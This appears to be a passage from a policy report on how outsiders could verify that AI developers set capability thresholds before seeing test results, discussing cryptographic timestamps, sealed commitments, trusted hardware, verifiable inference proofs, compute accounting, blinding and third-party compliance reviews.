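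Public logs make cheating by the operator easier to detect. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results together in pairs until one hash, the root, is left, forming a Merkle tree. To prove that an entry is in the tree, the operator supplies one neighboring hash for each level, and the reader recomputes the root. Each level halves the number of hashes, so a proof for about a million entries needs only 20 hashes (2^20 is 1,048,576). The operator can prove in a similar way that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, which shows that it has only added entries.

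The operator could still show one tree to the public and another to a favored client, so outsiders have to save the roots they receive and compare them with one another's. The log may record times to the second, but those times come from the operator's clock. Independent evidence of when an entry was made is only as precise as the interval at which outsiders save roots.

OpenTimestamps lets people verify a timestamp without trusting whoever runs the service. It gathers hashes from many users into a Merkle tree and writes the root into a Bitcoin transaction, which thousands of computers copy. Changing it would require more computing power than the rest of the Bitcoin network has. The method is cheap because one transaction can cover any number of files. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd stamped 750 million of the archive's files,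 so that even the archive's staff could not alter them unnoticed. In a single tree of that size, each file's proof would need about 30 hashes.

Bitcoin timestamps are imprecise, though. Todd writes that the time in a block is very likely right to within two or three hours, and almost certainly within a day. Confirmation can also take a few hours. OpenTimestamps offers a quick receipt from what it calls a calendar server, but the receipt is only a promise that the server will complete the proof later. Until it does, the user has to trust the server.

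In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) hashed the plan for each step of the study and timestamped it through OpenTimestamps. Because of this delay, the Bitcoin block for three of the steps came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the claim that the plan came first rests on Gracia's own logs. Waiting for the block before starting would have solved this, but even a block dated half an hour before the results would prove little, given the error in Bitcoin's clock. Neither the delay nor the clock error matters if a developer seals a threshold months before training a model.

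A developer can also use more than one timestamping service. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) describes a plan sealed on 4 August with an RFC 3161 authority and three OpenTimestamps calendars, before the random numbers that assigned the experiment's conditions were generated. The authority gives a precise time, and the OpenTimestamps record in Bitcoin protects against a dishonest authority.

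All these proofs can become unreliable over time. Criipto, which sells digital identity services, says a reader must check an RFC 3161 stamp for the hash, the authority's signature, and a valid, unrevoked certificate for the authority. Certificates expire, and hash functions can be broken. Haber and Stornetta named MD4 as a hash function that seemed reasonably secure, but by the mid-1990s a cryptographer had found collisions in it. They had foreseen this kind of problem. If a function starts to look weak, the owner can preserve the original date by stamping the old timestamp certificate again with a stronger function before anyone breaks the first.

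They also thought that a forger would struggle to find two colliding texts that both made sense. A sealed threshold has less of this protection because r is supposed to look random, so a cheat could try any value for it. A developer should therefore replace a weakening hash function early.

### The ten-threshold attack

Suppose a developer seals ten versions of its policy, identical except for the cut score, which rises from 10 to 100 percent in steps of ten. Each version has its own random number and a genuine timestamp. Six months later, the model scores 64 percent. The developer keeps nine versions secret and opens the one with a cut score of 70, showing truthfully that it fixed that cut score six months before the test.

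If the developer had picked one of the ten values blindly, it would have had a 40 percent chance of avoiding the safeguards, since only 70, 80, 90 and 100 lie above the score. Sealing all ten lets it avoid them after any result short of a perfect score. Sealing only the 100 percent version would have done the same, but a cut score of 100 would look absurd when revealed, while 70 looks reasonable.

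Todd gives the same warning, using a chat log as the example. Someone who wants to prove what a colleague said last year could have stamped two conflicting versions of the conversation at the time. Haber and Stornetta's rule for unopened stamps does not help here either. In their scheme, a client who cannot produce the matching document loses the claim, which deters people from claiming documents they never had. A developer with ten seals wants to use only one, so losing its claim to the other nine would not deter it.

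A developer can hide this trick with a Merkle tree. It puts its ten versions into a tree and stamps only the root, so outsiders see a single entry. When it reveals the 70 percent version, it supplies four neighboring hashes to connect that version to the root. An honest developer's OpenTimestamps proof also contains neighboring hashes, and a reader can't tell whether they come from strangers' files or from the developer's other versions.

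#### One numbered slot

A registry could give each developer one numbered slot for each model and type of danger, and readers could count only the commitment sealed in that slot. The developer could still timestamp alternative commitments in Bitcoin, but nobody would need to find them because they wouldn't count.

Somebody would have to decide what counts as one developer and one model, or companies would get extra slots by registering through subsidiaries or renaming their models. The slot would also have to hold a commitment computed directly from the full text, because a single Merkle root could cover all ten versions. A text that refers to another sealed text for its cut score would also let a developer fit all ten versions into one slot.

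A safety framework could serve as the registry. If OpenAI printed one commitment beside each threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the copies that archives and journalists already keep would show when each commitment was published. Each commitment would appear in one place under the company's name, and readers could find any change by comparing versions of the framework. This would cost almost nothing and would not require a blockchain.

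#### Compulsory reveal

A rule could require developers to open every seal by a set date, but outsiders could enforce it only for the seals they know about. OpenTimestamps does not ask users for their names, so a developer can create seals that nobody else can connect to it.

A developer could also say that it had lost r, without which nobody can open the seal. If there is no penalty for this, the developers with the most to hide will be the most likely to use the excuse. The rule therefore needs to penalize failure to open a seal, whatever the reason.

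#### Counting unopened seals against the developer

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a similar penalty for audits of AI research agents. The researchers receive a fixed allowance for statistical error in advance. Every audit they start uses up some of it, even if they never finish the audit, so they can't run ten audits and present the best one as the only one.

For thresholds, readers could treat every unopened seal as if it contained the strictest one. The developer in the example would then do worse with ten seals than with one, because its score of 64 percent would count as crossing the threshold in each of the nine it refused to open. An honest developer that had sealed an early draft could open it and explain why it changed its mind.

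This rule also depends on knowing who made each commitment. The Ramanujan Machine, a mathematics project, runs a challenge in which entrants submit hashes of their solutions. It publishes the hashes in a table with names and times, so anyone can see that one entrant has submitted more than once. Entrants give their names because they want credit, but a developer sealing a spare threshold would prefer to stay anonymous.

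The slot therefore has to come first, because it makes anonymous seals irrelevant. Counting unopened seals then guards against a developer that replaces the contents of its slot several times and wants readers to look at only one version.

Haber and Stornetta suggested that a business could hash every document it creates in a day, list the hashes in a log, and timestamp the log. If an AI developer did this, staff could not later remove an awkward internal draft without leaving a hash that matches no document. Staff would have to log everything routinely, before anyone knew which drafts would matter, and the method cannot detect a draft left out of the log.

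Frequent seals can themselves reveal information. For example, competitors might infer from a new commitment in the biology slot that a model is nearly ready for testing. The developer can avoid this by publishing a commitment on the first of every month, with a fresh random number, whether or not the text has changed.

### Thresholds too dangerous to publish

Sealing is most useful for tests that a developer has a good reason to keep secret. A complete definition of a biological weapons threshold includes the test questions, and the most informative questions are about the steps where would-be weapon makers tend to fail. Publishing these questions would help weapon makers. It would also spoil the test, because text on the web ends up in the training data of later models.

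*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that OpenAI could follow its review process perfectly and the public would still learn nothing, because the standard it applies "has never been published". The post asks companies to publish their criteria before they decide whether a model meets them. When a test should not be made public, a sealed commitment would meet part of this demand. Readers would not learn the criteria, but they would know that the company wrote them before seeing the score.

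The developer could seal the cut score and the test questions separately and later open only the cut score. Each part needs its own random number. If both used the same one, opening the cut score would reveal that number, and outsiders could then check guesses about the questions against the sealed version.

Revealing only the cut score has limited value, because a threshold of 70 percent means little if nobody has seen the test. Someone with permission to read the questions has to judge whether they are any good. That person, who might work at a government institute that holds the sealed file, can use the cryptographic commitment to confirm that the questions are the ones the developer fixed earlier.

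*Safety cases we can check together*, a LessWrong post, proposes placing a copy of the deployed system in escrow, with a matching hash, and releasing it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models are ahead on every risk the developer tracks. A similar condition could work for releasing a cut score, but it would work less well for questions about making a pathogen, which may still be dangerous decades later.

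*Hashmarks* (2023) proposes hashing the answers to dangerous questions. Experts write and hash the correct answers, and the developer hashes its model's answers to see whether they match, much as websites check passwords. The developer must be able to compute the hash of any answer its model gives, so the hashes can't include a secret random number. Short answers are therefore open to the same guessing attack as a cut score between 0 and 100. Unlike a sealed threshold, this method protects the answers but leaves the developer free to choose its cut score at any time.

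### Timestamps in court

A court might have to decide how much weight to give a timestamp if a regulator or an investor accused a developer of inventing its threshold after the test. Under Article 41 of the European Union's 2014 eIDAS Regulation, a court may not reject a timestamp solely because it is electronic or because it is not a "qualified" one. If the timestamp is qualified, the court must presume that its date and time are accurate and that the data are intact, unless the other side proves otherwise.

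A qualified timestamp must come from a provider that national authorities have approved and must meet technical requirements, including a clock tied to international standard time. An ordinary RFC 3161 stamp or a Bitcoin proof from OpenTimestamps is still admissible, but the developer would have to persuade the court that it is reliable, probably with an expert. Paying for a qualified stamp makes sense for a developer that expects a dispute in Europe.

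American law makes electronic evidence easier to authenticate but does not presume that a timestamp's date is correct. Since December 2017, Federal Rules of Evidence 902(13) and (14) have let a party authenticate such evidence with a written certification from a qualified person instead of calling a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generates, such as a timestamp authority's log. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. According to the drafters' notes, the usual way to show that a copy is exact is to compare hash values.

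Authentication establishes only that the evidence is what the party says it is. An opponent can still argue that the clock was wrong or object on other grounds, such as hearsay. In the ten-threshold case, all ten timestamps could be authenticated. But American courts let each side demand relevant documents from the other and can punish a company that destroys them. That power is more likely than any timestamp to reveal the other nine thresholds.

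### Who has used sealed commitments

No AI developer or outside evaluator is publicly known to have sealed a capability threshold or cut score in this way. The closest examples are sealed answers and research plans.

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, February 2026) presented ten research-level mathematics questions to test AI systems. The mathematicians already knew the answers and posted them encrypted, to be unlocked about a week later. The encryption kept the AI systems from finding the answers online in the meantime and let the mathematicians show that they had solved the problems themselves.

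Researchers who seal their plans have found it hard to seal every later change. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of anomaly detection methods, registered hashes of its files at four milestones with OSF, a public registry for research plans. OSF kept them private until the paper appeared. The last two milestones were nearly two days apart, and the researchers recorded amendments between milestones in a private repository. Readers can check the original plan against OSF's record, but they must trust the researchers about the order of later changes. An AI developer that sealed its policy in January and adjusted the scoring method in June would leave the same gap.

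PRML is a tool built for this purpose, which an independent developer has funded himself since April 2026. It records an evaluation's metric, dataset, threshold and other details in a small file, then hashes the file and gets a timestamp for it before the test. Anyone can later check offline whether the result met the threshold and whether the file has changed. The founder's funding appeal, *PRML tamper-evident pre-commitment for AI evaluation claims*, says that adoption of this kind of check is close to zero. By late August, no customer had paid for a trial. The tool is listed in a catalogue of extensions for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, but this doesn't mean the institute has used it.

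The appeal offers evidence that few evaluators write down the pass rules and test plans they would need to seal. The founder read all 29 published case studies from a Singapore program that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. He could work out the rule for passing in three of them, and only one gave an explicit number. He also reports that *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a format for describing AI tests with room for hashes of private plans, checked 635 benchmarks for advance plans and found the entry filled in for 0.0 percent of them. He is selling a remedy, so he has a reason to emphasize how rare these plans are, but he has published his case-by-case record for Singapore.

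He also reports a good objection from an assurance firm, which told him that it already fixes its criteria in a written plan before each test. If the firm and its client both have a copy, neither can change the plan without the other noticing, so a cryptographic timestamp adds little for them. The timestamp is more useful to the public, who would otherwise have to trust two organizations that may both want the model to pass.

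The founder has also changed his own criteria, which readers know because he announced it. He first set 1 December 2026 as the deadline for outside adoption, after which the project would stop seeking more money. He later moved the deadline to 1 February 2027 and widened the definition of success, then posted a correction because the page still showed the old terms.

PRML cannot yet tie a sealed file to evidence from the test run itself, which its founder calls the main remaining technical gap. Even with that link, PRML would show only that the file came before the official run. Gracia admits making some of the study's predictions when part of the result was already known, including the prediction that a legal dataset would contain no official corrections.

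## Evidence of when the developer first knew the result

A timestamp can show that a threshold existed by 20 January. The proof also requires showing that nobody who wrote the threshold had informative evidence of the score by then. This is harder because, unlike writing a policy, learning a score may leave no record, such as when an engineer sees the number on a screen and mentions it over lunch.

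By the time a developer runs the official test, staff have usually had many chances to guess the result. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and during that time the developer saves copies of the unfinished weights, called checkpoints. Running a question set on a checkpoint may take an afternoon. Staff may also train a smaller pilot version, try out the unfinished model informally, or predict its score from the trend in earlier models' scores.

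Much of this early testing is good safety practice. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers' safety plans look for "precursor" abilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones and leave time to stop. A developer that avoided testing checkpoints to keep its policy writers ignorant would have a worse safety program. Early knowledge is therefore no sign of bad faith, but the developer needs to have fixed the threshold before gaining it.

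Outsiders need to establish the earliest date on which the developer could have known the result. They can do this only by showing when the developer first had something the test required, such as the questions or the model itself.

### Questions the developer has not seen

An outside body can write a test and keep it secret until the developer has published its policy. If the body releases the questions on 1 March, nobody at the company can have run a model on them in February.

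This reliably establishes the earliest date the company could have known its score on those questions, but it could have had informative evidence sooner, because it can write biology questions of its own. At the invented company in the first section, an engineer's informal trial gave 58 percent and the official test gave 66. If the official questions had been secret until March, the informal trial would still have led the policy writers to expect a score of around 60. Held-back tests work best where the company has no good substitute, for example because the test needs a laboratory or relies on knowledge that only a government holds.

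If the company runs the model on its own servers, it sees every test question, so the outside body needs a new set for the next model.

Questions last longer if each test uses a random sample from a large pool. A public randomness beacon, which publishes a new random number at regular intervals, can show the earliest time anyone could have known the sample. NIST, the American standards agency, runs a beacon that publishes a signed 512-bit number every minute. A group of companies, universities and other organizations runs another, drand, whose faster network publishes a number every three seconds. Two parties could agree in January that the number for noon on 10 March will pick 200 questions from a pool of 5,000. Nobody can know that number, or the sample it picks, in January, though users of the NIST beacon have to trust NIST not to look at numbers before publishing them. Drand's members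 could predict a number only if enough of them colluded.

The parties must specify in advance which drand number they will use and the rule that turns it into a list of questions. The faster drand network produces 1,200 numbers an hour, and a developer that could choose afterwards would pick the number that gave the questions on which its model did worst.

Drawing test questions at random hides very little from a developer that already has the full question pool. Suppose the company has run its model on all 5,000 questions and got 64 percent right. A random sample of 200 has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the official score will fall between roughly 57 and 71 percent about 95 percent of the time. If the company sets the cut score at 70, it has about a 96 percent chance of staying below it. The beacon would prove that the official run took place after noon on 10 March, but the policy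 writers would already have known roughly what score to expect.

The outside body therefore has to keep the whole pool secret as well. It can publish a hash of the pool at the start so that it can later show it didn't change the questions. Because the beacon determines which questions are used, the developer can then be sure that nobody hand-picked the hardest ones, and the public that nobody picked the easiest.

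### Signed logs and sealed hardware

A developer can also keep a signed log of its evaluations. Each entry holds a hash of the model's weights, a hash of the test, the score and the time. If an outsider receives a copy of each entry as it is made, the developer can't later change a score or attribute it to a different checkpoint.

But neither the log nor a timestamped hash of the weights shows that testing didn't start before a given date. A hash stamped on 5 March shows that the model existed by then, and staff may have been testing it since 12 February. Including a beacon number in a log entry shows that somebody signed the entry after that number appeared, but the run could have taken place earlier. The person who holds the signing key could also enter a false score or leave a run out.

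Special hardware can tie the signature to the run. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a sealed-off part of a computer where even the computer's owner cannot read or alter what happens. The chip signs an attestation, which is a statement of which software it loaded, with a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that runs safety tests this way. The developer sends its encrypted weights into the TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test, so neither sees the other's secrets. The TEE runs the test, then signs and publicly logs a statement that binds the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. An outside body could use this to keep its questions secret even during the test. If the test code also used a beacon number to choose the questions, the signed statement would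 show that the run took place after that number was released.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud because the TEE they used did not support graphics chips (GPUs). The model produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. They also had to compress the model, and it scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed version on the GPU. If a model scores close to the threshold that triggers a commitment, a difference that large could decide whether the developer has to add safeguards.

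Newer GPUs have built-in TEEs, which removes most of the slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured throughput losses of 1 to 3 percent on Nvidia's B200 chips with well-configured software, and 30 to 40 percent with standard software. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports delays of about 21 to 30 percent on a single older chip. Even the largest of these slowdowns is tolerable for a test that a developer runs a few times per model, so speed is no longer a good reason to refuse to use a TEE.

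A better objection is that readers have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and that the developer usually has the chips in its own building. Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that security specialists generally think unlimited physical access is enough to defeat a chip's attestation. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which one to trust. But a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could leak the weights or the questions.

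### Proofs that need no special chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody carried out a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to test scores. The developer publishes a hash of its model's weights. For each test question, it then produces a proof that a model with those weights gave the stated answer. Together the proofs establish the score, and anyone can check them without seeing the weights. The developer can later prove, on request, that a model it deployed has the same weights.

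In 2024 this worked only for tiny models. The largest language model that South and colleagues tried had 250,000 parameters, hundreds of thousands of times fewer than a modern commercial model. Proving one token of its output took 2,781 seconds and required a 219-gigabyte key. At that rate, proving a test with 500 one-token answers would take 16 days. Checking each proof took under three seconds.

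Later systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that one of them, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove a run of a seven-billion-parameter model. The paper proposes a lighter method, in which the developer commits to all the intermediate values of a computation in 5.8 milliseconds and later opens only those along a path through the network. The proofs are 3.4 megabytes, about 18 times larger than zkLLM's, but committing is fast enough that a developer could commit to every test it ran and prove only the ones somebody questioned.

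In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one GPU and needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the model. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's speed, proving a test of 500 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take just under 80 minutes, and the proofs would fill about 9.4 gigabytes.

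Requests cannot be longer than 1,024 tokens, though, which is enough for a multiple-choice question but far too little for tests in which a model spends hours attacking a simulated network. Solberg (2026) adds in *Sable* that a FlashProve proof by default checks only the single token that follows the text. Sable proves whole replies, in contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, for models of about 32 billion parameters. Proving 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as producing them. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Solberg intends it for models whose weights are already public.

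FlashProve and Sable also prove the output of a slightly different version of the model, one that calculates only in whole numbers. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and their results can vary with the hardware and the order of operations. For one model, Solberg found that the whole-number version chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3 percent of positions. But for two other models, the whole-number version scored within 1.7 points of the original on two standard tests.

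These proofs may be most useful after a model's release. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from a meeting on AI verification, current methods can feasibly prove which version of a model is running. Such a proof would let users check that they are using the model that outsiders evaluated, so a company could not have a weak version tested and then sell a strong one.

### Earlier runs that left no record

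Signed logs, TEEs and mathematical proofs cover only the runs that the developer chooses to show. An attestation with a beacon number from 10 March proves that the run took place no earlier than 10 March, but the developer could still have run the same model on the same test in February on another machine. If the model always chooses its most likely next token, as it must in FlashProve, an earlier private run of the whole-number version gives exactly the same score as the official run.

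To rule out a rehearsal, outsiders would have to account for everything the developer's chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this compute accounting. A verifier estimates how much computing the chips performed and subtracts what the developer declared. If little is left over, the developer can't have made any large undeclared use of the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests collecting receipts for all workloads and checking that they add up to the data centers' full capacity.

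These methods were designed to find secret training runs, which use far more computation than a test. Suppose a model answers 500 test questions with 2,000 tokens each, or one million tokens in total. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, it needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The whole test then takes about 2 × 10^17 operations.

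*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example of how imprecise the accounts can be. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an operator might declare a run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The undeclared 5 × 10^24 operations would be enough for 25 million of these tests. Even if the accounts for such a run were accurate to one part in a million, the error could hide about 50 tests. According to the forum post *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, checking totals alone would probably not be enough even for an international agreement on AI development.

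Shavit proposes a more detailed record, in which each chip would save a copy of the weights in its memory at random moments and store a hash of the copy. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the training history behind each hash. The design targets large training runs, but Shavit mentions that the snapshots could also cover chips running a finished model, as chips do during a test.

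Snapshots logged by the chips would seldom catch a test. Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days. A three-hour test on eight chips uses one chip-day, so it has about a 10 percent chance of leaving any snapshot, and inspectors would then have to pick the right chip. By comparison, a training run on 10,000 chips for 60 days would leave about 60,000 snapshots. The developer could also run its test on older chips that lack the logging feature, or on chips that the rules exempt for small-scale research. Even a complete log would not show who had read the model's answers.

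Compute monitoring is better suited to dating the start of training, before which there was no model to test. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data center's power supply. It detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. One way of hiding a run avoided detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the meter still caught at least 87 percent of such runs over a full day. If monitors could confirm that a company's training run began on 1 February, any policy that outsiders held by then would predate the model's test results, and nobody would need to account for individual tests.

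A power meter doesn't show which model a data center is training. Shavit's training histories might, because they include the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights and other random choices. A developer could take its seed from a beacon number published on 1 February. If it could then prove that the finished weights came from that seed, the weights could not predate 1 February. Verifying such histories was an open research problem when Shavit wrote. A developer could also have trained a near-identical model earlier from a different seed, but this would have taken as much computation as training the real one and shown up on the meter.

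Developers often build a new release by training an existing base model further, and staff could have tested that base model months before the new work began. The safe assumption is then that the developer could have known the result as early as the start of the base model's training, which may be a year or more before the release.

### Keeping the threshold's authors away from the scores

A developer that can't prove nobody ran an early test may still be able to show that the people who set the threshold had not heard the result. Blinded drug trials, in which the people involved do not know which patients received the drug, rely on a similar rule. ICH E9, a guideline on trial statistics that European, Japanese and American regulators agreed on in 1998, says that the sponsor should finalize its statistical analysis plan before breaking the blind, and should keep formal records of when it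 did each. Staff may examine the data and update the plan while they are still blinded.

An AI developer could keep its evaluation results in a system that the people who set the threshold can't open until the policy is public. To check that the test works, they could see how often the grading software failed to read an answer, but not how many answers were right. The developer would record when these people finalized the threshold and when they first gained access to the scores, and outside reviewers could inspect both records.

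The same guideline says that the results of any interim analysis, an early look at the data, should stay confidential and that the staff who conduct the trial should not see them. Some trials therefore have an independent committee that sees the interim data and can recommend stopping if patients are at risk. An AI developer could similarly have a safety team test every checkpoint and act on the results without showing them to the people who write the threshold. Under this arrangement, the invented company's engineer would have reported the 58 percent only to the safety team.

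Blinding is harder in an AI company, however, because anyone who uses an unfinished model for daily work soon learns how capable it is without opening a results file. The people who write the threshold would have to avoid the company's newest models, which is difficult when their job is to understand what those models can do. Executives who approve the threshold would have to do the same. At OpenAI, the internal group that weighs the scores also makes recommendations to top management, so the company would need a separate process for setting cut scores.

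Separation of roles can't exclude every leak, because a conversation leaves no entry in an access log. But to fake the separation, several people would have to stay silent about breaches of a rule they had all been told to follow, and any of them might talk after changing jobs. Separation is also far cheaper than accounting for every chip. It is probably the most practical of these methods for a developer that wants to test early and still make credible commitments.

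### How likely the trigger looked

A developer may prove that it had no results from a model and still have known roughly what they would be from the previous model's scores. The timing condition doesn't account for such hints, since no company could prove that it lacked them. Readers have to judge separately how uncertain the results were when the developer made the commitment.

Suppose a company's last five models scored 10, 15, 27, 31 and 42 percent on a test. The average gain was 8 points, so the next model should score about 50. The company sets its cut score at 60 and proves that it has not started training the next model.

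To reach 60, that model would have to gain 18 points, 10 more than average. The past gains were 5, 12, 4 and 11, with a standard deviation of about 4. If future gains follow a bell curve with exactly that average and spread, the chance is under 1 percent. But four gains are too few to establish the spread, and allowing for this (with Student's t-distribution) raises the chance to about 6 percent. The same calculation gives these chances for other cut scores:

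| Cut score | Next model reaches it | Model after next reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 82% | 92% |
| 50 | 50% | 83% |
| 55 | 18% | 65% |
| 60 | 6% | 40% |
| 70 | 1% | 9% |

The next model scores 51, below the cut score of 60, so no safeguards are triggered. The company can truthfully say it set the cut score before it knew the result. But with that cut score, an honest company would have avoided the safeguards 94 percent of the time, while a company that chose the cut score after seeing the result would have avoided them every time. The outcome therefore barely helps readers tell the two apart. Proving the date also adds little, because the company had so little to gain from cheating.

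With a cut score of 50, the honest company would have had an even chance of having to apply the safeguards. If its model scored 49, readers would have good reason to suspect that the company chose the cut score after seeing the result, and proof of the date would answer that suspicion.

A trigger that the model is almost certain to reach has a similar weakness. With a cut score of 45, the company expects to need the safeguards and would probably promise them after the test too. The promise may be expensive and valuable to the public, but making it before the test is little evidence of how the company would treat an unwelcome surprise. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic expected its coming models to be near or over the biological threshold, so a new promise to protect the next one would have been largely an announcement of its plans.

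A model is more likely to reach the threshold if the company leaves it unchanged. A threshold of 60 constrains the company very little at the next release, but the model after that has a 40 percent chance of reaching it. A threshold that a company has kept through several releases is therefore better evidence than one it replaces each time.

All these figures assume that progress continues as before, which is doubtful. Barnett and Thiergart quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2023 that predicting a model's abilities before training it was "like a fun guessing game for us". They argue that nobody can rule out sudden jumps. For instance, extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.6's failures at the simulated network attack would not have predicted Mythos Preview's successes. If such jumps are common, 6 percent is too low, and the invented company took a larger risk than the table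 shows.

The company also knows more than the public, including the results of pilot runs and how much more computing power it plans to use, so it may be nearly certain of an outcome that others consider uncertain. It could reduce this advantage by publishing a dated forecast of the next score alongside each threshold. A company might exaggerate its chance of reaching the threshold to make the commitment look bolder, but after several releases readers could compare its forecasts with the scores. Barnett and Thiergart found no such track records in 2024, and they warn that models may become dangerous before there have been enough model generations to build one.

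## Outside reviewers and custodians

Most of the drafts, early scores and forecasts that show what a developer knew when it wrote a threshold are in the company's own files, which outsiders can read only with its permission. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to admit outside reviewers, but so far these reviewers have mostly examined how dangerous a model is or how well a safeguard works, not when the company settled its rules.

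A published policy has one date, but the shared document in which staff wrote it usually records who made each edit and when. At the invented company in the first section, the policy's drafters heard on 12 February that the unfinished model had scored 58 percent, and the company published a cut score of 70 on 3 March. Readers of the published policy can't see what cut score the earlier drafts had. If the drafts had 60 until 14 February and 70 afterwards, the drafters would have to explain why they raised it two days after hearing the result. If the drafts had said 70 since early January, before training began, the company would still fail the timing condition, since staff can change a draft until somebody approves it, but there would be much less reason to suspect the drafters.

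Minutes show who approved a threshold and when, and test logs show when staff first ran the model on a relevant test. Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down. Homewood, Williams and colleagues note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management.

A reviewer with this kind of access could find out when Anthropic first concluded that Claude Opus 4 might need ASL-3. That date is missing from the argument over Anthropic's May 2025 security change. At OpenAI, a reviewer could check whether the "pre-determined" indicative thresholds existed before staff tested the models they were meant for.

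### Checking the order from inside

There seems to be no published procedure for checking that a threshold was set before a result came in. The steps below are this report's own, and apply that timing condition to the records that reviewers could see under proposals for AI audits.

1. Before reading any files, the reviewer writes down which model and threshold the check covers and what counts as informative evidence of the result.
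2. The reviewer collects every version of the commitment, including internal documents with different cut scores, and asks the company to sign a statement that there are no others.
3. For the threshold, the test, the cut score and the safeguards, the reviewer finds the last change and the final approval. The latest of these dates is C, when the company fixed the commitment.
4. From the edit history and the minutes, the reviewer lists everyone who wrote, edited or approved the text.
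5. The reviewer finds out when training began, both for the model and for any base model it grew out of. If C is earlier, the order holds and the check can stop.
6. Otherwise, the reviewer looks for the earliest test of the model or an unfinished version of it. Evaluation logs are the obvious place to start, but records of computer use may reveal runs that nobody logged, and staff may have mentioned scores in chat messages.
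7. The reviewer checks which of the people who shaped the text could open those scores, and interviews each of them separately about when they first heard a result.
8. The reviewer publishes the dates, the evidence for each, and any records that the company withheld.

At the invented company, training began on 1 February and approval came on 3 March, so the reviewer would have to continue past the fifth step. A search of the logs and messages would find the trial of 12 February, unless somebody had deleted the records of it.

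The main weakness is that evidence could be deleted, because the edit history and the logs are on the company's servers, where an administrator may be able to change them. The reviewer should compare them with copies that the company doesn't control, such as drafts it emailed to an outside law firm. Even then, the reviewer can report only that a search found no sign that the company knew the test results before it made the commitment. That finding is stronger evidence if the reviewer, rather than the company, chose the files and the interviewees.

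### Compliance reviews and assurance levels

Homewood and colleagues propose that developers commission compliance reviews, in which an outside party checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. They call a separate check of whether the framework is any good an adequacy review. Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to compliance reviews when the paper came out in May 2025.

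The reviewer could be one of the Big Four accounting firms, an evaluation organization such as METR, a consultancy, a law firm, a security or AI auditor, or some combination. METR is among the authors' employers, so the paper is not entirely disinterested on this point. Homewood and colleagues sketch three levels of ambition:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and evaluation firm | Big Four firm and subject experts |
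| Evidence | Public documents, organization charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also operational records, codebases and monitoring systems |
| Standard | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A full list of specific controls |
| Public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Key stakeholders learn | Nothing more | A summary report | Detailed results |
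| If the company falls short | No delay | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A minimalist review would provide almost no evidence of whether a threshold was set before a result, because the reviewer would see little that the public can't. In a mid-level review, the reviewer might obtain drafts and minutes and could ask staff what they knew. Only a comprehensive review would clearly cover the technical records that could show when the first test was run.

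An annual review may also come too late. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 less than seven weeks later, so a yearly reviewer would have to reconstruct several releases from memory and old files. Homewood and colleagues also consider reviews triggered by specific events, and a change to a threshold would be a good trigger.

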